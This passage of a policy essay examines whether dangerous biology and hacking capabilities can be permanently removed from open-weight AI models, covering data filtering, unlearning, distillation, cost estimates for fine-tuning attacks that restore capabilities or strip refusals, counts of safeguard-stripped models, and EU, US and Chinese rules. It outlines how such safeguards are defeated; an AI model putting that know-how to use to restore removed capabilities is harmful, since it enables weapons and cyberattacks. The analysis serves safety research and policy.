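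Roland and colleagues point out that larger models were still better at the deleted subjects in absolute terms. Filtering has the same problem. They also measured how well the models predicted text, not whether the models could carry out tasks.

The method could suit open-weight developers, who could publish the version without the modules. In a July 2026 statement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named this research as a possible way to make open-weight models safer. Anthropic collaborated on the research but has not applied the method to any of its Claude models and isn't sure it ever will.

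All these methods require training a model from the start. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes a way to create a removable part in a finished mixture-of-experts model. Such models divide much of each layer into separate units called experts and send each token to only a few of them. Further training on dangerous text changes only chosen experts, and those experts are switched off during training on general text. Dangerous knowledge should then build up in the chosen experts and fade from the others, so that the developer can delete it. But the rest of the network stays frozen, so any dangerous knowledge stored there would presumably survive.

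### Copying only what the model shows

A developer with a finished model can also train a new one to imitate it. Companies already use this method, called distillation, to make smaller and cheaper models. The new model starts with random weights and learns to match the old one's predictions. If the old model has gone through unlearning, the new one learns its remaining skills but not the capability that was removed. Similarly, a shipyard building a new ship to do only what an old one does with its shaft locked would have no reason to install an engine.

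In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first showed why it matters to start from random weights. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their predictions were almost identical, even on Korean text. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model relearned the language much faster than the English-only model learned it. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to imitate the same predictions, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

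The two imitators behaved alike before the fine-tuning, so the difference must have been in their weights. This is some of the clearest evidence that a model can behave exactly as if it lacks a skill and still have most of what it needs to recover that skill.

Training a full copy is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model instead of starting over:

New weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

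A larger α erases more of the old model, and β sets the strength of the noise. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, each weight keeps 40 percent of its value and gains a little noise. The damaged model is then trained to imitate the unlearned model until the damaged model recovers at least 95 percent of its useful ability. More damage makes the removed capability harder to relearn but takes longer to repair.

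At its strongest setting, distillation was as resistant as retraining on perfectly filtered data, while using 60 to 80 percent as much computing and needing labels for only 0.01 percent of the training data. But including the original model's training, the total is about 1.6 to 1.8 times the computing of one training run, whereas a filter planned in advance can add less than 1 percent. Distillation therefore makes the most sense for a developer who discovers a dangerous skill late, or who intended to make a distilled copy anyway.

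The method worked less well on a more realistic model. With Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight model from Google, it slowed relearning on both the biology and hacking questions in WMDP, but general knowledge fell by almost 5 percent. Some existing methods had a similar trade-off. The team repaired the model with text equal to only 0.015 percent of its original training data, so a company with more resources might get a better result.

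### Is hacking separable from programming?

Most of these successes involve bodies of knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower kinds of behavior. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, so removing those documents removes the facts. A model can be rude without knowing any particular facts, and filtering out rude text has not reliably prevented rudeness.

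Hacking depends partly on knowledge, such as the details of known attacks, and a filter could probably remove much of that from the training data. But finding a new flaw mostly means reading code closely and noticing where it will do something its author didn't intend. A programmer who fixes a missing length check has to recognize that it is missing and understand what would happen without it, and an attacker has to do the same. Even if a developer removed every document about computer security, the model would still learn from an enormous number of ordinary bug fixes.

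Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* acknowledges that some dangerous capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly. Filtering out enough training data to stop a model from finding software flaws would probably also make it a poor programming assistant, which few developers would want to publish.

The evidence from actual releases is thin and not very encouraging. OpenAI filtered the training data of gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge," according to the model's documentation, quoted in Fortune (2025). Yet *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites a 2025 finding that an implementation of filtering was ineffective on gpt-oss. The cause might be a weak filter rather than a limit on filtering in general, but outsiders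 can't easily tell because companies say little about what they remove. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the labs are "incredibly secretive" about it.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is the most relevant case for hacking, and by far the largest. Moonshot's filter left most of the model's measured hacking ability intact. The filter covered only two stages of training, so a more thorough one might have done better. But the result would also make sense if most of the skill came from learning to program. To tell these explanations apart, a developer would have to remove security material from every stage, then test both hacking and ordinary programming. If the two skills declined together, a stricter filter would be of little use.

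## How hard must restoration be to count as permanent?

For practical purposes, a developer has removed a capability permanently if restoring it costs more than getting it some other way. Published experiments are far from showing this for any downloadable model. *Deep Ignorance* provides the strongest evidence so far, but the failed attacks it reports each used only about $24 of computing at today's prices. The training material would probably cost an attacker far more, but only one attacker has to pay for it, because anyone who restores a capability can publish the restored model.

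### What restoration has to cost

Restoring a capability that a developer has removed takes money, computing, data and expertise. How much it takes matters only in comparison with the alternatives. Someone might sensibly spend $50,000 restoring a capability if the alternative was training a new model for $50 million, but not if another free model already had it.

Call the restoration cost R and the cost of the cheapest alternative A. The alternative might be a different open-weight model, a closed model with weak safeguards, a hired expert or a new model trained from scratch. Removing the capability then makes it more expensive to get by:

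min(R, A), the smaller of the two

A developer can raise R with better methods but has little control over A, which falls whenever somebody publishes a more capable model. Once A is below R, making restoration even harder achieves nothing. If a newer free model has the removed skill, the removal is pointless, but it can become permanent because nobody will bother to restore the skill.

The Navy has an easier problem than AI developers do. Judging by the refits of the 1980s, returning a battleship to sea costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and a private owner would get very little for the money.

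### What the computing costs

Training a model takes about six operations per weight for each token of text, two to process the text and four to work out the corrections. The models in *Deep Ignorance* had about 6.9 billion weights, and the longest attacks used about 300 million tokens:

6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can sustain about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on this kind of work. This estimate is cautious, since O'Brien and colleagues averaged 5.6 × 10¹⁴ when they trained their models. At the lower speed, one chip would finish the attack in under nine hours.

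Renting an H100 cost $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026, based on actual transactions. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) also gives a median advertised price of $3.53. At these rates, the attack would cost about $24 to $30.

The real attacks took about 17 hours on two newer chips, or 34 chip-hours. If that figure covers all four attacks together, as the paper's wording allows, each took 8.5 chip-hours, almost exactly as calculated. If each attack took 34 chip-hours, the price would be closer to $100, and even that wouldn't deter anyone.

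However, the filtered models still lacked much of the knowledge after the $24 attack. Restoring all of it must cost more, but no more than training an unfiltered model of the same design from scratch. That took O'Brien and colleagues about 15,600 chip-hours, which would cost roughly $43,000 today. The computing needed for full restoration therefore costs somewhere between $24 and about $43,000.

The price of computing can also go up. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. But a student could still afford this attack even if the price rose tenfold.

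Larger models cost more to attack. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many weights, so the same attack would cost almost $10,000 if the model used every weight for every token. Very large models usually use only a fraction of their weights for each token, which would lower the price, but dividing the work among many chips would raise it. The weights alone would fill the memory of about 35 H100s, and running that many chips together takes some skill.

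### Why data may cost more than computing

O'Brien and colleagues estimate that good training material for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expert help. They base this on the WMDP test and its accompanying datasets, which cost more than $200,000 to make. If they are right, the data would cost roughly a thousand times as much as the computing.

The researchers used 24,453 scientific papers that Li and colleagues had already chosen for their relevance to the test, an advantage that a real attacker might lack. An attacker starting from nothing would have to know which papers matter, and anyone who knows that already has much of the expertise the model was supposed to provide. Dangerous material would also be harder to find than these fairly harmless papers. Still, nobody knows how good the material has to be, and a carelessly chosen collection might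 work nearly as well.

A lack of training data is probably a weaker barrier to restoring hacking skill. Security contests publish their puzzles, often with solutions, and a computer can check whether an attack has worked. A model can therefore practice thousands of times without an expert grading its answers. This is another reason to expect biological knowledge to stay removed longer than hacking skill.

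### One restoration can serve everyone

Someone who refits a museum ship ends up with one working ship. Someone who restores a model can give it to everyone, so the cost for each user is:

R ÷ n + c

Here n is the number of users and c is what each one pays to download and run the model. A $1 million restoration split among 10,000 users would cost each of them $100. In practice they would probably pay nothing toward the restoration, because the person who did it would publish the model for free.

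In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) describe how a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result, so that ordinary users who may lack the resources to modify the model themselves can download it. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.3. Z.ai has a commercial interest in open weights, so it has little reason to exaggerate this problem.

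Modified models already circulate widely. The security firm 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for models whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed. Its *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 originals published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Other people repackaged each one 2.4 times on average, mostly as compressed files that run on home computers. One producer's 192 models led to about 1,800 repackaged copies.

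Deleting a model does not necessarily remove every copy. One account that had published 936 repackaged models later disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs reports that copies survived elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still considers takedowns a significant barrier to many casual users. Both can be right, because a casual user may give up after one failed search while a determined one keeps looking.

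The skill needed to strip safeguards can also fall quickly. 10a Labs counted about 89 original stripped models a month until November 2025, when a free tool automated most of the work. The tool accounted for more than half of that month's new stripped models, and the average then rose to about 338 a month. 10a Labs did not measure how soon a stripped version appears after a developer releases a new model.

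*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports 11,598 models without safeguards from an earlier period. The number of new ones rose from 42 a month in April 2023 to 872 a month by March 2025. The models averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. Far fewer people must have used them, since one person or automated system can download a model many times.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, modified open-weight image generators have already become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

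These numbers show how modified models spread, but they don't show that anyone has restored a missing capability. The people in both studies were mostly removing refusals, which is much easier than restoring a capability. Many of the models were also small. In the 10a Labs study, 41 percent had between 3 and 8 billion weights. 10a Labs also used an AI model to sort the results without checking its accuracy against human judgments, so its counts are approximate.

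Most of this work seems to come from hobbyists, as about 61 percent of the producers published only one model. If restoring a capability cost $1 million, most hobbyists would drop out, leaving companies, criminal groups and governments, some of which would keep the result private. A high restoration cost could therefore do a lot of good without making the removal permanent. But paying customers don't always keep their models private. One company commissioned a model without safeguards from a well-known producer, and other people then published 73 repackaged versions of it.

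### Attacking a model before releasing it

A developer can estimate the restoration cost by attacking its own model before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that they tried to make the larger of the two gpt-oss models as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and at least $1 million to spend on computing but could not build such a model from scratch. That budget is about 40,000 times the cost of the attack in the worked example.

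The team mainly used reinforcement learning, which has a model attempt many tasks and strengthens the behavior that earns rewards. Rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests cut its refusals to nearly zero and left its general ability intact. For biology, the team also trained the model to search the web and gave it specialist questions, some from OpenAI's private collections. For hacking, the team trained the model on 264 contest puzzles, in which the player breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden string, and blocked websites that contained the solutions.

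The model's biology scores rose substantially, partly because it had stopped refusing. But it beat OpenAI's closed model o3 on only one of four internal tests, by one point, and did about as well as o3 on tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

The hacking training made little difference. On professional-level puzzles, the improvement was small enough to be chance, and the model failed every simulated network unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal safety group reviewed the results and concluded that the model had not reached the High level in either subject.

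This was a much more serious test than checking how often a model refuses, but it had important gaps. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools were simple. They also did not try the most obvious way to restore a removed capability, which is to give the model back the documents that OpenAI had filtered out, although they suggest this might have improved the model further.

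There may have been little lost capability to restore. OpenAI had filtered out some hazardous material and cut several biology datasets roughly in half, but gpt-oss still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut. The cut seems to have had little effect, so the test was more a measure of how dangerous an ordinary model could become than of how well a removal would hold.

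OpenAI was also testing a product it wanted to release. Having SecureBio and other outside reviewers helps, but the company chose the attacks and made the final decision.

The hacking result soon went out of date, so a reassuring test of one open-weight model is weak evidence about the next. Wallace and colleagues blamed most of the failures on general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too soon. Developers have since made open-weight models much better at long tasks, as Kimi K3.1 Pro's results on AISI's simulated networks show.

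The idea has spread since then. Tse and colleagues say worst-case tests with hostile fine-tuning should be a necessary step before developers publish weights. They also describe how Z.ai released GLM-5.3 first to selected security partners, then more widely through its own service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. They describe those evaluations in general terms and don't say whether Z.ai attacked its own model, as OpenAI did. Outsiders can also run such tests. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes a way to check whether fine-tuning can recover capabilities in specialized biology models.

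### Why failed attacks cannot prove permanence

Even many failed attacks can't prove that a capability is permanently gone, though a single success proves that it can be restored. Suppose testers make 100 independent attempts and all of them fail. A method that works 3 percent of the time would still fail all 100 attempts in about one case in 20, so the testers couldn't confidently rule it out. An attacker who then tried that method 100 times would have a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

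Even this calculation is too generous, because it assumes that the attacker uses the testers' methods, and someone may invent a better method next year. O'Brien and colleagues say that tests like theirs can give only a lower bound on the worst possible behavior, and that other attacks would probably elicit worse behavior from their models.

The attacker also has the advantage of going second, because the developer has to settle on a defense before release, while the attacker can study the published weights and then decide how long to train. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the attacker keeps training. They applied six defenses to four open-weight models and fine-tuned each defended model at three learning rates, which control how much each training step changes the weights.

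In all 72 of these runs, the defended model was more harmful at the end than at the start. In the worst case, on a Llama model at the highest learning rate, the defenses made almost no difference by the end. But one defense kept harmfulness low on one model throughout, and some attacks also made the model less capable. Zloczower and colleagues mostly studied defenses that protect a model's refusals, so their numbers may not apply to filtered models, though an attacker can keep training those for longer too.

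A developer can honestly claim that specific attacks, with a specific budget, had failed by a specific date. The claim is useful if the budget is large and the attacks are varied. It becomes less useful over time because attackers get better tools while the published weights stay the same.

### Deactivated guns

Deactivated firearms are a closer physical precedent for released AI models than museum ships are. Collectors, theaters and film companies own many of these guns, nobody can watch every owner, and a few people badly want the guns to work again.

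Some people have restored disabled guns. Attackers in Paris in January 2015 used guns that a Slovak shop had sold legally after they were altered to fire blanks, a milder change than full deactivation, and that someone had then converted back. In July 2016 a gunman in Munich killed nine people with a pistol that, according to German police, had been a working weapon, then a disabled theater prop, then a working weapon again. We can't tell from these cases how often people restore disabled guns, but they show why a standard that stops most owners may still not be good enough.

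In December 2015 the European Commission adopted common EU rules for deactivating guns. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/2403* (2015) aims to make guns "irreversibly inoperable," a much stricter goal than the Navy's "unserviceable." An official body must inspect each gun, mark it and issue a certificate. The Commission revised the technical standard little more than two years later in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/337* (2018), which has applied since June 28, 2018. The revision shows that regulators may need to update even a standard for irreversibility, though it doesn't prove that anyone had defeated the first version.

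The EU also stopped relying on physical deactivation alone. In 2017 it amended its main firearms law to require owners to declare guns deactivated under the common standard. Lawmakers evidently wanted a record of who had these guns even though nobody was supposed to be able to fire them. The publisher of an open-weight model has no record of who has copies of it.

A new deactivation standard doesn't change guns that were already deactivated. The UK government's guidance, *Deactivated firearms*, allows guns deactivated before the EU rules to receive a certificate that is valid only in the UK. The problem is worse for models, because an owner can bring an old gun in for more work, but a developer can't apply improved methods to copies people have already downloaded.

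Guns are easier to disable than models in one important respect. A deactivated gun only has to look right, so a gunsmith can ruin every part that makes it fire, and an inspector can see the damage. A model has to keep working after its developer removes the dangerous part, and nobody can see whether that part is gone. Even if instructions for restoring a gun spread online, each owner still has to do the physical work, whereas anyone can download a model that someone else has restored.

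### When a comparable model is already public

Some developers argue that removing a capability matters little if people can already get it elsewhere. Their concern is marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what already exists. In the earlier formula, this means A is close to zero, so even a perfect removal would make the capability hardly any harder to get.

The argument is sound, and OpenAI relied on it in part. Wallace and colleagues found that on most biology tests another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. They had not fine-tuned the other models for maximum danger, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. Moonshot's version of the argument, in defense of Kimi K3.1 Pro, is weaker because the models it cites are closed.

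Whether two models are comparable depends heavily on the test. When Amazon (2026) introduced Ergo, it reported a score of 74.2 on a public programming test, slightly ahead of Anthropic's closed model Opus 5.5 at 71.3. On Amazon's private programming tasks, Ergo scored 65.4 and Opus 5.5 scored 85.3. The gap was wider on a science test, where Ergo scored 21.3 and Opus 5.5 scored 61.2. These tests don't measure dangerous abilities, and Amazon was not making an argument about risk. But a developer that wanted to call its model no more dangerous than existing ones could choose a test that supported the claim. Tse and colleagues note that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what is already available.

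Small increases in capability can also add up. If ten developers in turn each release a model 5 percent more capable than the last, the tenth is 63 percent more capable than the model they started from. Yet each developer can truthfully say that something almost as good was already public. Wallace and colleagues warn about this themselves and say that developers should also consider absolute risk. One remedy is to compare every new model with both the latest release and what was available on a fixed date.

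*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) goes further and claims that restricting open weights misses the real problem. Researchers have also stripped safeguards from closed models, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, through the fine-tuning that many companies offer customers. This is a fair criticism of anyone who thinks closed models are safe from fine-tuning, but a company that offers fine-tuning can inspect the training data, test the resulting model and close the customer's account. The argument is also about whether to publish weights, so it isn't a reason to leave a dangerous capability in a model whose weights will be published.

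Marginal risk is a good reason to concentrate on the most capable models. Removing a capability matters most when no other open-weight model has it, because the alternatives are then expensive and every month of delay counts. It matters much less for a model well behind the others, but may still be worth doing if the burden is small. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering out dangerous biology added less than 1 percent to the computing. The case for removing hacking skill from a model that trails its rivals is much weaker, because the developer might have to give up a good deal of programming ability while making almost no difference to what attackers can do.

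## Who answers for a released model, and what could a disabling rule require?

The developer is formally responsible for a released model, but once others have modified it, often nobody is responsible in practice. The main AI laws in the European Union and the United States require developers of powerful models to assess and manage risks, but none appears to require anyone to remove a dangerous capability irreversibly. People who modify a released model rarely take on a developer's duties. A rule could close part of this gap by allowing release only if a named capability would be expensive to restore, but no developer has yet shown that a highly capable model would meet this requirement.

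### The developer's duties in Europe

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, usually whoever develops the model and puts it on the European market under their own name. Offering the weights for download counts as putting the model on the market, even if the developer is outside Europe. A developer that uploads its weights to a site such as Hugging Face is still the provider.

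According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must document their models for regulators and for companies that build on them. They must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers based outside the EU must appoint a representative there. Developers that release a model free of charge under an open-source license are exempt from the documentation and representative requirements.

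This exemption covers only paperwork, and it doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk." The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is in this category, and the largest open-weight models probably are. Providers of such models must test them against attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft.

A developer can't escape these duties by making the model safer. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) reject the argument that safeguards remove a model's systemic risk. A company that filtered dangerous biology out of a very large model would therefore still have all its duties, and the filtering would be one way to meet them. The guidelines also excuse providers of older models from unlearning when it would be impossible or too burdensome.

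The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a voluntary code that companies can follow to show they comply with the Act, comes closest to requiring tamper resistance. Signatories promise safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure," including fine-tuning attacks, given how they plan to release the model. If the weights were public, refusal training that a user can undo in an afternoon would be hard to defend under this standard. The code lists data filtering and initially withholding the weights as possible safeguards, but requires neither. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company must not release the model, or must withdraw or recall it "as necessary."

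Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to order a recall too, and to fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall would remove the official download page but not the copies other people hold. Fines are unlikely to come quickly. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission's AI Office has relied mainly on technical talks with companies and expects to use its formal powers when talks fail.

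### When someone who changes a model becomes responsible

Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly alters its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Modifiers who can't find out or estimate that figure use a fixed threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, it is:

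10²⁵ ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

At the H100 speed and October 2026 rental price used earlier, this much computing would cost about $6.3 million. The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance*, scaled up to Kimi K3.1 Pro with every weight in use, would take about 5 × 10²¹ operations, less than 1/600 of the threshold. Even an attacker who spent $1 million on computing would stay well below the threshold.

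The Commission wants to spare the many people who adapt models for ordinary purposes, and it assumes that more computing means a bigger change. That assumption is reasonable for new skills but not for suppressed ones, which a little fine-tuning can bring back. The one-third compute threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat someone who restored a weapons capability with less computing as the new provider. But the Commission tells modifiers in its FAQ that they become providers only in exceptional cases, specifically above the threshold, so a modifier below it could fairly object.

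Hobbyists may fall outside the rules. The Act covers models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity," whether or not the supplier charges for them. A person who strips a model's safeguards for fun and uploads the result may not meet that condition. Most of the producers that 10a Labs found had published only one such model.

When a modification is below the threshold, the original developer is normally the only one with duties for the model. The Commission says developers can't reasonably foresee how very large modifications will change the risk, which suggests that it expects them to consider how smaller ones will.

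### What changed in 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change the main duties for general-purpose models. Most of the changes concern other matters, such as later deadlines for high-risk systems like those used in hiring, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The AI Office is preparing guidelines on who is responsible when someone substantially modifies a high-risk system, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

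The amendment does include something close to a rule about a specific capability. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban, which has applied since December 2, 2026, covers general-purpose image generators as well as purpose-built apps, according to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* by the law firm Paul, Weiss. A general-purpose system breaks the rule if people can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material "without requiring significant technical modification" and the provider hasn't put reasonable safeguards in place.

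Even here, lawmakers did not require providers to remove the capability. They say the ban should not prevent providers from developing the underlying technical ability, and they list data cleaning, refusal training and output filters as acceptable safeguards. For open-weight models, a lot will depend on what counts as a significant modification. A regulator could argue that running a free tool that automatically strips safeguards is not significant, while a developer could respond that any change to the weights is significant.

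### The American states and China

California, New York and Illinois mainly require large developers to explain what they are doing about risk. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) was the first state law specifically on the safety of the most advanced AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it measures catastrophic risks, decides whether its safeguards are adequate before deployment, and uses outside assessors. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53* notes that the framework must also cover security for "unreleased model weights," so that requirement no longer helps once a developer publishes the weights.

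New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. New York will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to the trade publication The Paypers. Illinois will add annual independent audits in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor could check whether a developer ran the fine-tuning attacks it promised.

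These laws could reveal a careless release, but each developer largely sets its own standard for an acceptable release. Incident reporting also works less well for open weights, because a developer may never learn what people do with downloaded copies.

China's proposed export controls deal with who receives AI technology. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported in July that Beijing was apparently considering restrictions that would cover open-weight models. But according to AsiaOne, the October draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. Officials could perhaps use licensing to ask for safety tests on a new model, but the reported terms don't require developers to remove any capabilities.

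### What a license can do

A developer can also set conditions in the model's license, but many open-weight models come with standard software licenses that allow almost any use. DeepSeek-R1 uses the MIT License, which provides the software "as is," much as the Navy hands over its ships.

Meta's license for Llama 3.1 is stricter. Users may not develop illegal weapons or malicious software with the model, and they must cover Meta's losses if a third party sues over their use of it. If they break the terms, Meta can end the license, and they must then delete the model. These terms resemble the Navy's sample contract, which bans sailing the ship, includes an indemnity and lets the Navy take the ship back. But Meta can't inspect every copy or check that anyone has deleted one.

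Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer can verify users' identities and release a model under an open-source license that restricts uses posing a significant risk to public safety, without losing the exemption from paperwork. But the license must also let people pass the model on, so a developer could check everyone who downloads the model from its own site and still have no control over who gets copies from them.

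To enforce a license, a developer has to learn about the breach, identify the person responsible and sue in a country whose courts can reach them. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects weights, since a training process, not a person, sets their values. A developer can sue for breach of contract without relying on copyright, but only against someone who agreed to the contract, and a person who got the file from a stranger may not have.

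Licenses work better against businesses that host models for others, because those businesses can be found and have customers to lose. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) urges policymakers to pay more attention to such firms. Hosting firms could refuse to host a model with a restored capability, which would probably stop many casual users, but it would do little to stop a criminal group with its own hardware.

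### Why responsibility is harder to pass to strangers

The Navy can hand responsibility to a museum because it has checked the museum's finances, requires insurance and can inspect the ship. Without those protections, a recipient's promise to pay for any harm may be worth very little. As a rough guide, the threat of a lawsuit costs someone who misuses a model:

p × min(L, W)

Here p is the chance that a victim identifies the person and wins, L is the loss, and W is what the person can pay. Suppose someone with $50,000 uses a model to cause $10 million of damage, and has a 2 percent chance of being identified and losing a lawsuit. Their expected cost is $1,000. Making them liable for the full $10 million would not change that. Prison is a stronger threat, but it also depends on catching them.

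Insurance would increase the amount a person could pay in damages and give the insurer a reason to check that person before covering them, but nobody has to buy insurance before downloading a model. A large developer is easy to find and can pay far more, so a duty on the developer is much more likely to change what happens.

Developers can reasonably object to being held liable for every crime a stranger commits with their model, but that objection is less convincing against a duty to test for foreseeable misuse before release. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) criticizes safety proposals that assume a single company controls a product's distribution and can govern what happens downstream. The criticism applies well to rules that would make open-weight developers monitor their users. It is also a good reason to place the main duties before publication, when one company still controls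 the weights.

### What a removal rule could look like

A workable rule would first name a capability specific enough to test, such as effectively helping a novice make a known biological weapon, or breaking into a well-defended company network without human help. "Dangerous knowledge" would be too vague. To limit the burden, the rule could cover only models that are more capable overall than any open-weight model available on a fixed date.

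Next, the regulator would set a minimum cost for restoring the named capability, say $1 million for computing, data and expert help. Independent testers would get the weights, that budget and the documents the developer had filtered out. The model would fail if their most successful attack raised the capability above the level they could reach, with the same effort, using open-weight models that were public on the fixed date.

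A developer that failed the test could remove more of the dangerous capability and try again, or keep the weights private and offer hosted access, with monitoring and the power to ban users. If even hosted access was too dangerous, it could not release the model at all. A developer that passed would get a signed certificate listing the attacks, the budget and the date.

The budget would need a safety margin, because restoration will probably get cheaper. If the cost halved every year, a $1 million barrier would fall to $125,000 after three years. To still have a $1 million barrier by then, the model would have to withstand an $8 million attack at release.

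Even without fine-tuning, Kimi K3.1 Pro would probably fail a hacking test if the fixed date were early 2026, because no earlier open-weight model had reached its level on AISI's networks. A carefully filtered model might pass a biology test, but nobody has published the results of a $1 million attack on one. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss came closest to this design.

Europe could adopt much of this by building on its voluntary code. Companies that follow the code are already supposed to define measurable levels of capability, make their safeguards resist fine-tuning and, in many cases, bring in outside evaluators. The code doesn't set a minimum cost for restoring a removed capability.

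An American version of the rule might also have to survive a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections. For this rule, those protections would probably mean clear criteria, quick decisions and prompt court review.

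### The case for the rule

The best argument for acting before release is that there may be no good way to act afterward. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export license to give foreigners access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide, according to Khawam (2026) in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Nobody could switch off a model that people had already downloaded.

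The rule would also let most open-weight releases go ahead. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues for looking beyond a choice between open and closed models, and a test for one capability fits that approach. At present, a company that spends heavily on tamper resistance gets little for it. The rule would give developers a commercial reason to invest in better removal methods, because a method that worked would let them release their models.

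Some supporters of open weights might accept a narrow rule. Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organizations signed a letter in 2026 that defended open weights and asked for targeted measures instead of sweeping restrictions, as Slater recounts. A rule about one named capability would be very targeted, though many of the signatories would no doubt dispute the details, and Nvidia has an interest in selling chips to people who run their own models. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea" but would still require their developers to reduce risks to acceptable levels.

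### The case against, from advocates of open weights

The strongest objection from advocates is that a rule in one country may mostly change which country's models people use. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) points out that most of the capable open-weight models are already Chinese. An August 2026 article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would push users toward Chinese models without slowing China's progress. A demanding test could have the same effect, though milder. The dangerous capability would still arrive a few months later, and universities and small companies would have built their work on another country's model.

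Restrictions could also hurt defenders. Truth on the Market argues for a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread widely. Screening users first draws criticism too, with another article in Just Security warning that making developers check their customers' identities would destroy the core of open access.

These arguments are strong against a rule that requires removing hacking skill, at least if only a few countries adopt it. Removing that skill might make a model worse at programming, which would give its users a good reason to switch to a rival. The arguments are much weaker against a similar rule for biology, because filtering out dangerous biology can affect a model's other abilities so little that most users would have no reason to switch.

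Governments could also offer developers incentives to comply. Hedlin wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a safe harbor, meaning legal protection for developers who meet certain conditions. One condition could be passing an outside test of whether dangerous capabilities have been removed.

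### The case against, from people who would stop such releases

Others think the rule would allow too much. Seger and colleagues argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that the risks of publishing some future models may outweigh the benefits. On this view, a certificate based on failed attacks is weak evidence for a decision that nobody can reverse. A missed attack might be tolerable if the worst result was a few more break-ins, but not if it could help someone start a pandemic.

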